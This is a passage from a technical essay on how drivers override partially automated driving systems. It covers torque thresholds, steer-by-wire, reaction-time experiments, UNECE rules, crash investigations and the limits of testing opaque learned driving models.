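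In both cases, the drivers' minimum time to collision was longer on average with the blend than without it. Several drivers still crashed with the blend in the urgent case. Zhou and colleagues class only one of the 32 drivers as clearly worse off with it, so some of those who crashed may have done about as badly without it. Drivers also tended to brake later with the blend, perhaps because they expected help.

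A fixed half share is unsuitable for an override. If the driver brakes at 8 m/s² and the system does not brake, the car slows at only 4 m/s², and the stopping distance from 30 metres per second doubles from 56 to 112 metres. UNECE requires the driver's input to take priority, so α, the driver's share in this formula, must rise to 1 for the control that the driver is overriding.

The manufacturer chooses the rule that sets α, so the driver does not set it directly, and different rules rely on different inputs. Lv and colleagues derive the driver's permitted share from measurements of attention and muscle state. That makes sense when a distracted driver is returning to the task, but if a camera misjudges a driver in sunglasses as inattentive, the rule would withhold control even if that driver is trying to avoid a crash. The system can reasonably use such measurements to decide how gently to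 withdraw, as long as they never limit how much control a determined driver can take.

*Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015) instead weakens the system's steering torque when the driver and the system steer in different directions. This suits an override better, since drivers override the system because they disagree with it. In one of two test scenarios, though, drivers' peak torque during lane changes appeared lower with no assistance than with either form of assistance, so the driver may still need some extra effort even when the system yields smoothly. The other scenario showed no difference.

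### When assistance returns

The system needs a rule for resuming as well as for yielding. If it yields at 3 N·m and resumes as soon as torque falls below 3 N·m, a driver who holds the wheel near that level will feel the motor switch on and off. Engineers avoid this with two thresholds, for example by yielding above 3 N·m and resuming only after torque has stayed below 1 N·m for a second. UNECE requires manufacturers to design the system's response to its boundaries so that it doesn't switch rapidly between active and stand-by modes, and the same precaution makes sense for driver override.

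Low steering torque does not always mean that the driver has finished overriding the system. A driver who moves half a metre left to give a lorry more room may need hardly any force to stay there. If the system resumes at that point, it will steer back towards the lorry. A better rule also requires the car to be near the middle of its lane and pointing along it before the system resumes.

The rules for steering and for speed are separate, so one action by the driver can end one kind of assistance and leave the other running. The table covers both what Regulation 171 requires and what it leaves to the manufacturer.

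| Driver's action | Steering assistance | Speed assistance | Resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a small steering correction | May stay active | Can continue | None needed |
| Steers past the threshold | Yields | Can continue | Maker decides |
| Brakes harder than the system | Can continue | Stops | Needs a separate action; under the 01 series, can be automatic after milder braking |
| Holds the car still with a brake | Can continue | Yields | Maker decides |
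| Accelerates harder than the system | Continues, unless the car exceeds the country's top speed limit | Yields | Automatic |
| Selects neutral | Maker decides | Cannot drive the car forward | Maker decides |
| Switches the system off | Stops | Stops | Only when the driver switches it on |

The second row is the most likely to confuse drivers. A driver might steer around a tyre on the motorway, return to the lane and relax. The car still holds 108 km/h and slows for traffic, so it feels assisted, but nothing is steering it. UNECE notes in its introduction that a system providing only one kind of assistance drops temporarily from Level 2 to Level 1. The driver has to notice this change even though the most obvious sign of assistance, the steady speed, stays the same.

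A driver has little time to notice that the car is going straight on in a bend. The car drifts sideways by s²/2R, where s is the distance travelled and R is the radius of the bend. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, it reaches the edge of the lane after 41 metres, or 1.4 seconds at 30 metres per second.

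Ending steering and speed assistance together would be easier to understand, but the car would slow down whenever the driver steered firmly, perhaps with a lorry close behind. A smaller change would be to have separate indicators for steering and speed, and a sound when steering assistance ends. Resuming steering assistance automatically removes much of the problem, provided the driver can tell when it has resumed.

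Letting drivers steer without switching off the assistance may also encourage them to use the wheel. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports a study in which drivers used to systems that switch off when they steer were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than drivers whose systems tolerate some manual steering. People choose their own cars, so the design may not explain the whole difference. Still, it is plausible that drivers hesitate to make a small correction if it switches off the assistance, and that this makes them slower to override the system when it matters.

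### Keeping the override independent

A written rule with a torque threshold of 3 N·m and a delay of 0.15 seconds behaves the same way whatever the driving model proposes, and a technician can check it by applying a known force to the steering wheel. A maker could instead train the model to yield to the driver by including the driver's torque among its inputs. The model might yield smoothly almost every time, but no reviewer could state the torque at which it yields, and that torque could change with the next round of training.

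The open-source system openpilot plans its path with a neural network. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, safety code on a separate real-time controller enforces the driver's ability to retake control immediately. That controller connects openpilot to the car, so it can block a command regardless of the network's output. The safety code also prevents the car from changing its path too quickly for the driver to react.

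Learned components can still help with secondary tasks. For example, the system can use a neural network that detects hands on the steering wheel to choose when to warn the driver or resume assistance, because an error there does relatively little harm. But it should yield to a strong push on the wheel whether or not the network detects hands.

The driver's input and the system's command must also be kept separate in the wiring. *Low Cost, Open-Source Testbed to Enable Full-Sized Automated Vehicle Research* reports that controlling the steering would require sending commands through the torque sensor's input, in effect imitating a driver's push. This is practical for a research car, but in a product it would mix the driver's input with the system's command in the signal that should be used to tell them apart.

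Limiting the steering motor's torque protects the driver even if the software fails. The steering rig in *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) could apply 70 N·m to the wheel, far more than any of NHTSA's test drivers produced. The researchers capped the torque at 5 N·m, or 27 N at the rim, so that a driver could overpower the motor. The cap works best in a component that the planner cannot reprogram.

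*OpenLKA* notes that torque limits can leave a lane-keeping system too weak for sharp curves. *A Study on Shared Steering Control in Driving Experience Perspective* (2018) found that high torque in a test car made the wheel heavy and moved the car abruptly, while low torque let the car leave the lane. Slowing the car before the bend is better than raising the limit, because it reduces the steering the car needs without making the motor harder for the driver to resist.

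The torque sensor can fail in two obvious ways. If it sticks at 4 N·m, the system detects constant driver input and assistance stays off. If it sticks at zero, which is more dangerous, the system keeps steering and never registers an override. A second sensor exposes either fault, but a disagreement between the two readings doesn't show which is wrong, so the safe response is to treat any disagreement as a failure and withdraw assistance. UNECE requires the system to do this gradually, if that is safe, and to inform the driver.

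Power steering may use the same torque sensor, so if the sensor fails, the wheel can become heavy just as the driver takes back control. According to Dols and colleagues' summary, UN steering rules allow a steering force of up to 300 N after a failure, six times the limit for an override. The off switch must therefore work without the torque sensor, and the manufacturer can also let the brake pedal cancel steering assistance.

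The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about overrides that exist in a design but don't work in practice. It had an automatic trim function, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail. On earlier 737s, a pilot could stop automatic nose-down trim by pulling back on the control column. Boeing disabled that cut-out for MCAS, which it had designed for situations where the pilot would already be pulling back.

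On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, a faulty reading from one sensor triggered the function repeatedly. Pulling back on the control column did not stop it. The pilots could stop it with thumb switches, but it could start again five seconds after they released them, and the captain of the first flight countered it more than 20 times. The second crew cut power to the trim motor, but the load on the tail then made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. Both flights crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing's redesigned version compares two sensors, acts only once per event and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it by pulling back.

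Drivers naturally react by steering or braking. Either should override the system without the driver having to diagnose the fault, and the system should not repeat an action the driver has just undone.

### Steering without a mechanical link

In a steer-by-wire car, no shaft connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. Sensors measure how far the driver turns the wheel, a computer commands a motor at the front axle, and another motor adds resistance to the steering wheel so that it feels connected to the road. Infiniti's Q50, introduced in 2013, kept a backup shaft that a clutch could connect, while Tesla's Cybertruck has no such shaft.

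In such a car, the driver can no longer count on physical strength to override the computer. If the computer ignores the steering wheel, the driver can turn it all the way without moving the road wheels. The blending formula then literally describes who is steering, because the driver's command reaches the road wheels only through α.

The 50-newton limit is also much less informative, because a motor creates the resistance at the steering wheel. The maker can set that resistance as low as it likes, and a light steering wheel does not prove that the car will follow the driver's input. A reviewer should turn the steering wheel by a known angle while the system is steering the other way, then measure how far the road wheels move and how soon.

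The designer must also decide whether the steering wheel turns when the system steers. Suppose the steering wheel stays centred while the system holds the road wheels three degrees left in a bend. A driver who takes over then commands zero degrees just by taking hold of the wheel, and the car straightens in the middle of the bend. Turning the steering wheel in step with the road wheels prevents this and shows the driver what the system is doing.

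Steer-by-wire also requires a different response to failures. In a conventional car, the system can shut off and the driver can still steer through the column, though with more effort. With steer-by-wire, the failed part may be the one that carries the driver's own commands. The link between the steering wheel and the road wheels therefore needs duplicate sensors, computers, motors and power supplies to keep working after a first fault, while the assistance can simply shut off.

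## Testing whether drivers can override in time

An override that passes every bench test can still fail on the road because the driver notices the problem too late. Engineers can find out whether drivers act in time only by putting people in a car or simulator and making the system go wrong.

The time before an override takes effect has five parts. The table follows a driver whose car begins to drift towards the next lane.

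| Part | What happens | What makes it take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The driver sees the lane marking getting closer | Eyes off the road |
| Understanding | The driver realises that the system will not correct the drift | A long spell of faultless driving |
| Deciding | The driver chooses to steer rather than brake | An unfamiliar remedy |
| Moving | The driver's hands reach the wheel and turn it | Hands in the lap |
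| The car's response | The tyres push the car back the other way | A high override threshold, or a fast drift |

Bench tests cover only the last part.

### How long it takes to leave the lane

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide has 0.9 metres on each side. UNECE normally allows a lane-keeping system to accelerate the car sideways at up to 3 m/s². The lateral jerk, or how fast that acceleration builds up, may average at most 5 m/s³ over half a second.

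Suppose a fault makes the system steer left on a straight road as hard as these limits allow. The acceleration takes 3/5 = 0.6 seconds to build up. By then the car has moved 5 × 0.6³/6 = 0.18 metres sideways and is drifting at 5 × 0.6²/2 = 0.9 m/s. It covers the remaining 0.72 metres in a further time t, where

0.72 = 0.9t + 3t²/2

which gives t = 0.46 seconds. The car reaches the lane marking about 1.1 seconds after the fault begins.

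The driver has to correct before the car reaches the lane marking, because by then it is drifting at almost 2.3 m/s and will not stop there. Even if the correction instantly produced an acceleration of 3 m/s² in the other direction, it would have to begin within 0.83 seconds to keep the car in its lane. The drift is also hard to see at first, since the car has moved only 2 cm sideways after 0.3 seconds and 10 cm after 0.5 seconds. A driver with hands on the wheel may feel it turn before the drift becomes visible.

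### Faults that come without a warning

Paula, Bauder and colleagues measured how drivers react when the system fails without warning in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023). They tested 32 drivers aged 24 to 46 in a simulator built from a Volkswagen Golf, which reproduced the behaviour of two production systems the researchers had driven on a real country road. After 8.7 kilometres, the car reached a bend with a radius of 190 metres and ran wide into the oncoming lane, where it was 2.75 seconds from colliding with another car.

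One driver distrusted the system and steered through the bend. The other 31 crossed the centre line. Of these, 29 had their hands on or between their knees.

| Part of the reaction | Average time |
|---|---|
| From touching the centre line to the first hand movement | 0.37 s |
| From the first hand movement to the start of steering | 0.44 s |
| From the start of steering to the largest steering angle | 0.65 s |
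| Total with hands off the wheel | 1.46 s |
| Total without the hand movement | 1.02 s |

The last row was calculated by subtraction because almost nobody in the experiment was holding the wheel. Both totals are longer than the 0.83 seconds in the example, although the car begins to respond before the steering reaches its largest angle. Timing also started only when the tyre touched the line, so the totals exclude the extra time a driver needs to notice a drift from the middle of the lane.

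Paula and colleagues give a range of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds for drivers with their hands off the wheel. They added the confidence limits for the average times of three parts of the response, so the range shows where the overall average probably lies, not how much drivers differ. If the three parts vary independently and roughly follow a bell curve, the reported spread implies that one driver in 20 needs more than about 2.1 seconds. A designer who plans for 1.74 seconds would give many slower drivers too little time. The researchers also chose young participants because drivers over 55 tend to react more slowly.

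Assistance seems to slow drivers' reactions. Paula and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which a crosswind pushed the car out of its lane on a straight road. Drivers using assistance took 1.27 seconds on average to steer, while those driving manually took 0.69. The 0.58-second difference is more than half the time the car in the example takes to leave its lane.

BMW's researchers got a more favourable result on real roads. For *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues had 20 people drive hands-free near Phoenix, Arizona, and analysed data from 18 of them. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat made the car drift towards the hard shoulder twice, first with an urgent warning and then without one. Drivers took hold of the wheel and began to steer between 0.42 and 1.44 seconds after the drift started. They reacted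 faster with the warning, even though practice should have helped them the second time.

Witt and colleagues conclude that attentive drivers can control such drifts. But several cars crossed the lane marking with one wheel, which the researchers accepted because the shoulder was empty. With a lorry alongside, the same reaction could end in a crash. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was attentive and the road was clear, and sometimes helped steady the car afterwards. The results therefore apply only to good conditions and to drifts as gentle as the ones BMW chose.

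Interviews afterwards showed, however, that eight of the 18 drivers believed the system was responsible for the driving, including seven of the 11 who had never used such a system. They had still watched the road and reacted quickly. It is hard to know whether they would do so after months of using the system without a researcher in the car.

### Limiting how hard the system can steer

Since drivers cannot react much faster, the designer has to make the drift slower. In the example, halving the limit on sideways acceleration increases the time the car takes to reach the marking only from 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, and halving the limit on jerk increases it to 1.3 seconds.

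A designer can instead start from the driver's reaction and calculate what the system may do. If a fault produces a constant sideways acceleration a, the driver's correction takes effect after T seconds, and that correction produces 3 m/s² the other way, the car stays in its lane if

aT²/2 + (aT)²/6 ≤ 0.9

The first term is the drift before the correction, and the second is the drift while the correction stops the car.

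| Time until the correction takes effect | Highest acceleration that keeps the car in its lane |
|---|---|
| 1.02 s (average without the hand movement) | 1.2 m/s² |
| 1.46 s (average with hands off) | 0.7 m/s² |
| 2.1 s (slow driver with hands off) | 0.4 m/s² |

These values ignore the build-up of the acceleration, so they are slightly strict, but they are still far below 3 m/s².

However, a low limit on sideways acceleration prevents the system from following some bends. At 30 metres per second, a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres requires a sideways acceleration of 0.9 m/s², so a system limited to 0.7 m/s² could not follow it. Paula's simulated car ran wide for the same reason. With a limit of 3 m/s², a car can follow a bend with a radius of 190 metres at no more than about 86 km/h. Regulation 171 requires the system to be capable of slowing down for bends, which would prevent the car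 from running wide if the system judged the bend correctly.

A better limit caps the difference between the steering the system commands and the steering the road requires. In the gentler bend, the system could then use 0.9 m/s² plus or minus 0.7. This works only if the car gets the road's shape from a source that does not share the planner's mistake, such as a map.

UNECE lets the manufacturer choose how to keep the car controllable. It lists several methods, including limiting the steering output, determining the type of road, monitoring the driver and adjusting the car's position in the lane. For example, moving 0.3 metres away from a lorry increases the margin on that side from 0.9 to 1.2 metres.

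### Drivers who see the hazard and do not act

Volvo's test-track experiments show that having eyes on the road and hands on the wheel is not always enough for drivers to override in time. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three experiments, with 106 drivers in total, on assistance that was highly reliable but that drivers had to supervise. After 30 minutes without trouble, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the assistance did not avoid.

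Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking at the object. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020) also shows these counts for Volvo Cars. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limitations and their duty to supervise it, but neither measure prevented the crashes. The drivers noticed the object in time but did not understand that they had to act, presumably because they expected the car to deal with it.

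Some drivers may have thought that the rubbish bag was harmless, or that Volvo would not let them hit anything dangerous, so the 28% crash rate cannot be used as an estimate for real roads. But the experiment disproves the assumption that an attentive driver will override in time, because these drivers were attentive by any measure a camera or steering-wheel sensor can provide.

Paula and colleagues also tested an unfamiliar override. The emergency braking system misclassified a turning car as an obstacle and braked hard, with a lorry close behind. Drivers could stop the braking only by pressing the accelerator. Seven of the 32 drivers pressed it before their car stopped. Of the others, nine did nothing, seven pressed the brake, and nine put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it.

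Before setting off, half the drivers had read instructions for this situation based on real car manuals. They did no better than the others, and only two of the seven drivers who pressed the accelerator had read them. The seven took an average of 0.82 seconds to move a foot and another 1.09 seconds to press the pedal. One first moved back and forth between the pedals, understandably, since a driver who feels the car brake hard may assume it has detected a real hazard. Manufacturers should not rely on drivers to override false braking with the accelerator merely because the manual explains how.

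### Takeover after a warning

Most published reaction times are measured from a warning. They come largely from research on Level 3 cars, where the driver may be reading or using a phone. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) lists average takeover times from 0.87 seconds for braking to 19.8 seconds for responding to a request with a countdown. In one study, drivers needed 40 seconds to stabilise the car.

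They also summarise a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they were not busy with something like a handheld phone, and when the warning used sound or vibration instead of only a visual message. But a driver who takes over quickly may still steer badly, and Pakdamanian and colleagues cite research in which the speed and quality of a takeover appeared to be independent. In a simulator, drivers who were warned five seconds before reaching an obstacle could take over within a couple of seconds, but they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots than drivers who were warned seven seconds before.

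These results help a designer choose a warning, but they cannot show that a driver will catch a silent fault. A warning tells the driver that something is wrong and that the car will not handle it, so the driver has much less to notice and work out. A warning can also come too late. In the road tests behind Paula's experiment, the instruction to take over the steering appeared about a second after the car had crossed the centre line.

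Pakdamanian and colleagues trained a neural network to predict takeovers from ten seconds of data on the driver's eyes, heart rate and other signals. It was 96% accurate at predicting whether the driver would respond and 83% accurate at sorting the quality of the takeover into three classes. A car could use such predictions to warn some drivers earlier. They don't help with a fault that the car has not detected, because the fault then triggers no warning.

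### Driver monitoring and warning times

A driver looking at a phone cannot notice the car drifting, so UNECE lets the system become active only if it can monitor whether the driver is disengaged. The system must check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and use gaze direction to judge whether the driver is watching the road. It may also use head position, for example when it cannot see the eyes. Looking at the instrument panel does not count as watching the road.

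The 2024 text sets the latest times for warnings at speeds above 10 km/h. If the driver keeps looking away, these times add up as follows.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the system must have done | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Asked the driver to look at the road | 150 m |
| 8 s | Repeated the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 240 m |
| 13 s | Told the driver to steer, or to steer and control speed, without assistance | 390 m |
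| 18 s | Begun to stop the car | 540 m |

When a driver's hands are off the wheel, the first request comes after five seconds, or after ten if the system can confirm that the driver is watching the road. A stronger request follows within another ten seconds, and the car begins to stop within ten seconds of that. So a driver could have both hands off the wheel for up to 30 seconds before the car starts to stop. BMW's test car responded more quickly to a driver who looked away. It warned the driver after three to five seconds, demanded a takeover four seconds later and began to stop after another four.

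Either sequence is slow compared with a steering fault. A driver may look away for four seconds without receiving a warning, while the car in the example leaves its lane in 1.1 seconds. Monitoring makes it less likely that a fault coincides with a long glance away, but it cannot protect the driver during that glance, so the steering limit has to.

A short glance back at the road may also restart the five-second timer. UNECE requires the glance to last long enough for the situation, and at least 0.2 seconds. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2 would watch the road only 4% of the time. UNECE therefore also requires a strategy against repeated glances away, such as requiring a longer look back. A reviewer should test this pattern, because a system could meet the five-second limit even when the driver rarely watches the road.

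For a manoeuvre that the system starts itself, the 2024 text requires at least three seconds' notice where possible. In that time, the driver has to notice the message, check the mirror, judge the speed of any approaching car and reject the manoeuvre if necessary. A car approaching in the next lane and travelling 10 metres per second faster gets 30 metres closer in those three seconds. Because "where possible" allows shorter notice, a test should use the shortest notice that the manufacturer allows.

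These times do not apply to every car. The 01 series lets systems skip some requests to hold the wheel, and GlobalAutoRegs describes the 02 series as strengthening the monitoring and changing the warning strategies. A reviewer needs the times from the version under which the car was approved. The first two digits of the approval number identify that version, with 00 for the original text.

Research informed these revisions. UNECE's document list shows that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, presented a study of driver monitoring in May 2025 and studies of controllability and driver reactiveness in July. In November it presented justifications for proposed changes to the alert that tells drivers to take control. In December it proposed that manufacturers report cases in which a car starts a manoeuvre while the driver is disengaged. However, tests of how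 people react cannot show whether cars approved under the earlier versions crash less often.

The European Transport Safety Council remains opposed to hands-off assistance, arguing in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that people are poor at supervising a machine for long periods. BMW's results show that some drivers can take back the wheel quickly, but they do not resolve the Council's objection, which concerns drivers whose attention has faded.

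### What crash investigators found

NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) have found the same failures when investigating real crashes in the United States. The NTSB also makes recommendations.

In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The lorry would have been visible for about ten seconds, but the Tesla driver neither braked nor steered. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It recommended that manufacturers find a better way to check a driver's engagement than measuring torque on the steering wheel.

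The crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 is closer to the steering example. Autopilot steered a Tesla out of its lane towards the end of a concrete barrier. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds, and the driver, who died, did not try to steer back. The NTSB concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on the system. It also criticised Tesla's driver monitoring as ineffective. In Culver City two months earlier, another Tesla had followed a car that then changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine. The Tesla accelerated and hit the fire engine, much as drivers hit the revealed object on Volvo's test track.

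NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. Its second, opened in 2021, reached a different conclusion. Early on, it examined 16 crashes at scenes with emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although the cars had detected hands on the wheel.

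NHTSA had identified 467 crashes that fit a pattern when it closed the investigation in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In another 111, the driver accidentally switched off the steering assistance, and the car then left the road. An override threshold that is too low can therefore also contribute to a crash.

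NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver engagement were too weak for a system that allowed drivers so much freedom, leaving a critical safety gap. Tesla had already issued a recall to strengthen those checks, but updated cars had also crashed, so NHTSA immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall was sufficient.

Two Fords with hands-free assistance hit stationary cars at night in early 2024, killing three people. When NHTSA widened its investigation in January 2025, it noted that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary vehicles at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, to avoid false braking. At those speeds, only the driver or emergency braking could prevent such a crash. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Teslas that had run red lights or entered the wrong lane while using Full Self-Driving, including how much time the drivers had to respond.

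### Does assistance prevent more crashes than it causes?

None of these investigations shows that drivers crash more often with assistance than without it. Investigators see failed overrides, but not the crashes avoided when a driver steered back into the lane or the car braked for a queue while its driver was distracted. Drivers have also travelled billions of miles with Autopilot, so even hundreds of crashes could be a low rate.

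Tesla's published figures, in which its cars travel much further between crashes with Autopilot than without, are not a fair comparison because drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile whoever is driving. A fair comparison needs the same kinds of road, drivers and cars. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, came closer to this in 2024, when they compared Nissan and BMW cars with different levels of assistance and found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Emergency braking, by contrast, has cut rear-end crashes by about half in IIHS's research. Cars with assistance usually have emergency braking too, so in a simple comparison, crashes prevented by emergency braking can look like a benefit of assistance.

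Official crash counts are hard to compare between systems. Manufacturers have had to report serious crashes with Level 2 systems to NHTSA since 2021, but NHTSA does not receive the distance driven with each system. A company whose cars send it data automatically will also learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. In Europe, the public sees even less. *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, also from the European Transport Safety Council, objects that reports on system failures, dangerous behaviour and near-collisions stay confidential.

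Experiments count every driver, including those who override in time, but the researchers choose the fault and the drivers know they are being watched. Together, the two kinds of evidence support only the conclusion that drivers sometimes fail to override even when they have time and are looking at the hazard. It is unknown how often this happens on the road or whether the benefits of assistance outweigh it.

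### A test plan

This plan would let a designer or reviewer check every step of an override, from the driver noticing a problem to the car responding. The participant numbers are proposals.

| Test and participants | Scenario | Pass criterion | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering robot on a track, no drivers | The system steers wrongly at its limits, and the robot corrects it after set delays | The car stays in its lane with the longest delay that the maker assumes for drivers | How long drivers really take |
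| Simulator, 60 drivers with hands on and 60 with hands off | A silent drift after 30 faultless minutes, with traffic in the next lane | No wheel crosses the marking in either direction | How drivers behave when the danger is real |
| Test track, 60 drivers | The car ahead changes lane and reveals a soft dummy car | The driver avoids it without losing control | How drivers behave on a familiar commute |
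| Public road with a safety driver, 20 drivers | A gentle drift towards an empty shoulder, half with a warning | The car stays in its lane without the safety driver's help | How distracted drivers cope, or what happens in dense traffic |
| Simulator, 60 drivers | The system announces a lane change with the shortest permitted notice while a faster car approaches | The driver stops the manoeuvre before the car crosses the marking | Whether drivers still read such messages after a year |
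| Ordinary use, several hundred owners for a year | No planned fault; the maker records glances, hands and overrides | Long glances away and late overrides do not increase | How often rare crashes occur |

The robot test should come first. If the car leaves its lane after a delay of 0.9 seconds, there is no point in recruiting people, and the maker has to reduce the steering limit. The maker should also set the pass criteria before testing. Witt's drivers passed because none of them lost control, but several would have failed a test that required the car to stay in its lane.

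Participants should include older drivers, people with less strength, and both new and experienced users. None should work for the manufacturer. Each driver can be truly surprised only once, so testing a new fault usually requires new drivers. In Paula's experiment, half the drivers had already experienced the false braking when they reached the bend, and may have trusted the car less because of it.

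Small groups can also give false confidence. If all n drivers pass, the failure rate among similar drivers could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95% confidence. For Witt's 18 drivers, that is 15%. Sixty successes bring it down to about 5%, but it takes about 300 to reach 1%. Even one failure in a hundred would be a poor result for a fault that happens often. Reviewers should therefore consider the pass rate together with how often the fault is likely to occur.

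Independent tests can supplement the manufacturer's own. Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme for car safety, has a protocol called *Assisted Driving* that assesses driver monitoring, cooperation between driver and system, and what happens when the system fails. Under its balance principle, strong assistance cannot make up for weak driver engagement. This gives manufacturers a reason to improve monitoring as well as steering, but a good grade does not show that a particular driver will catch a particular fault.

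In every planned test except the year of ordinary use, the testers choose the faults, such as the car drifting left or ignoring a stationary vehicle. Drivers who pass these tests may later face a learned driving model that fails in a way nobody thought to include.

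## The case against driving models that reviewers cannot inspect

Critics say nobody can predict how a "black box" will behave in untested situations, but they use the term for two different problems.

### Sealed and opaque models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for both proprietary models, whose makers can keep outsiders from inspecting them, and models too complicated for anyone to understand, including specialists with full access.

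The company behind COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, keeps its workings secret. Experts designed the tool by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could probably understand it if the company published it. The software in the diesel emissions scandal was also secret, and in Hermanns and Steffen's *Let's Talk AI with Holger Hermanns*, the computer scientist Holger Hermanns points out that it contained no AI. Carmakers had built in functions that worked against their customers and the public. Car owners had no right to inspect the software, and Hermanns wants them to have that right.

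Other models are open, but it is still hard to tell how they make decisions. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, studied open-source vision-language models, which take in images and produce text. Oh and Lee could read the models' internal probabilities but still had to run experiments to find out what the driving decisions depended on.

Disclosure solves only the problem of secrecy. It would have exposed the diesel software to anyone able to read the code. But Hermanns doubts that the German approval authority has enough software expertise, and courts were still deciphering the code some seven years after the scandal broke. If a carmaker published the weights of an end-to-end model, even an expert would see only a very long list of numbers.

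### The argument against opaque models

The main argument has four premises:

1. Road tests cannot cover the rare situations in which a driving system might kill someone.
2. Reviewers must therefore judge how the system will behave in situations that nobody has tested.
3. To do this, they need to know what its decisions depend on.
4. An opaque model does not reveal this.

If all four are true, reviewers have no sound basis for approving an opaque model.

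A reviewer can use the two-second braking rule to work out what the car will do behind a slow tractor, even if nobody has tested that case. An end-to-end model may have braked correctly behind a thousand cars, but the reviewer cannot tell whether it responds to the shrinking gap or to the brake lights ahead. If it responds to the lights, it may hit a trailer whose lights are broken.

### How far a car must drive to prove that it is safe

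If a car is involved in F deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Fn) when F is small. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below F, the car must drive so far that a car with rate F would have only a 5% chance of getting there without a death:

e^(−Fn) = 0.05, which gives n = ln 20 / F ≈ 3/F

NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates that 1.10 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2025. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 273 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, made the same calculation with slightly older figures. It imagined a fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. The table also applies their method to less serious events.

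| Event | Rate for human drivers, per 100 million miles | Distance the fleet must drive without one | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million miles | 26 days |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million miles | 9 weeks |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |

These distances assume a perfect record. One death during the test would raise the required distance from 273 million miles to about 431 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculate that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

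Even the largest driverless fleets have had trouble reaching such distances. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argues that Waymo's 96 million miles with passengers are too few to draw conclusions about deaths. A fleet with the average American rate of road deaths would have a 35% chance of driving that far without one, so a record with no deaths would be weak evidence of safety.

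*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) disputes the larger estimates, objecting that RAND and two companies used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula.

Kalra and Paddock were writing about fully autonomous cars. With driver assistance, a clean record reflects the driver's corrections as well as the system's behaviour, so it is weaker evidence about the system. Customers could cover the distance quickly, though: a million cars that each drive 1,000 assisted miles a month would pass 273 million miles in about eight days. But that evidence would arrive only after the cars go on sale, which is too late for the reviewer who has to approve them.

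The calculation also assumes that the car does not change. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that every software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. If the maker updated RAND's hypothetical fleet once a month, each version would drive 1.8 million miles. Driving that far without a death would show only that the death rate is below about 164 per 100 million miles, or 150 times the national average.

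Being unable to inspect a driving model also weakens the road tests that are supposed to make up for it, because miles driven before an update may not count as evidence about the updated system. An engineer who changes one threshold in a written rule can argue that earlier miles on which the rule never applied still count. Retraining a network can change all of its weights at once, and if nobody knows what its decisions depend on, nobody can say which of the earlier miles still count.

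Ladkin (2025), replying to Koopman in the same discussion, does not consider RAND's conclusion outdated and notes that two earlier aerospace studies reached similar conclusions. The premise about road tests is sound for deaths, at least before a system goes on sale, but not for ordinary crashes, which a modest fleet can measure within months.

### When a model learns the wrong cue

Suppose a network learns to drive by imitating people, using ten camera images a second. In one minute of driving, the driver brakes once, for three seconds. A model that always repeats the driver's previous action will be right on 598 of the 600 images, or 99.7%. It will be wrong only when the driver starts braking and when the driver stops braking. On the road, it would have only its own previous action to repeat, so it would never begin to brake.

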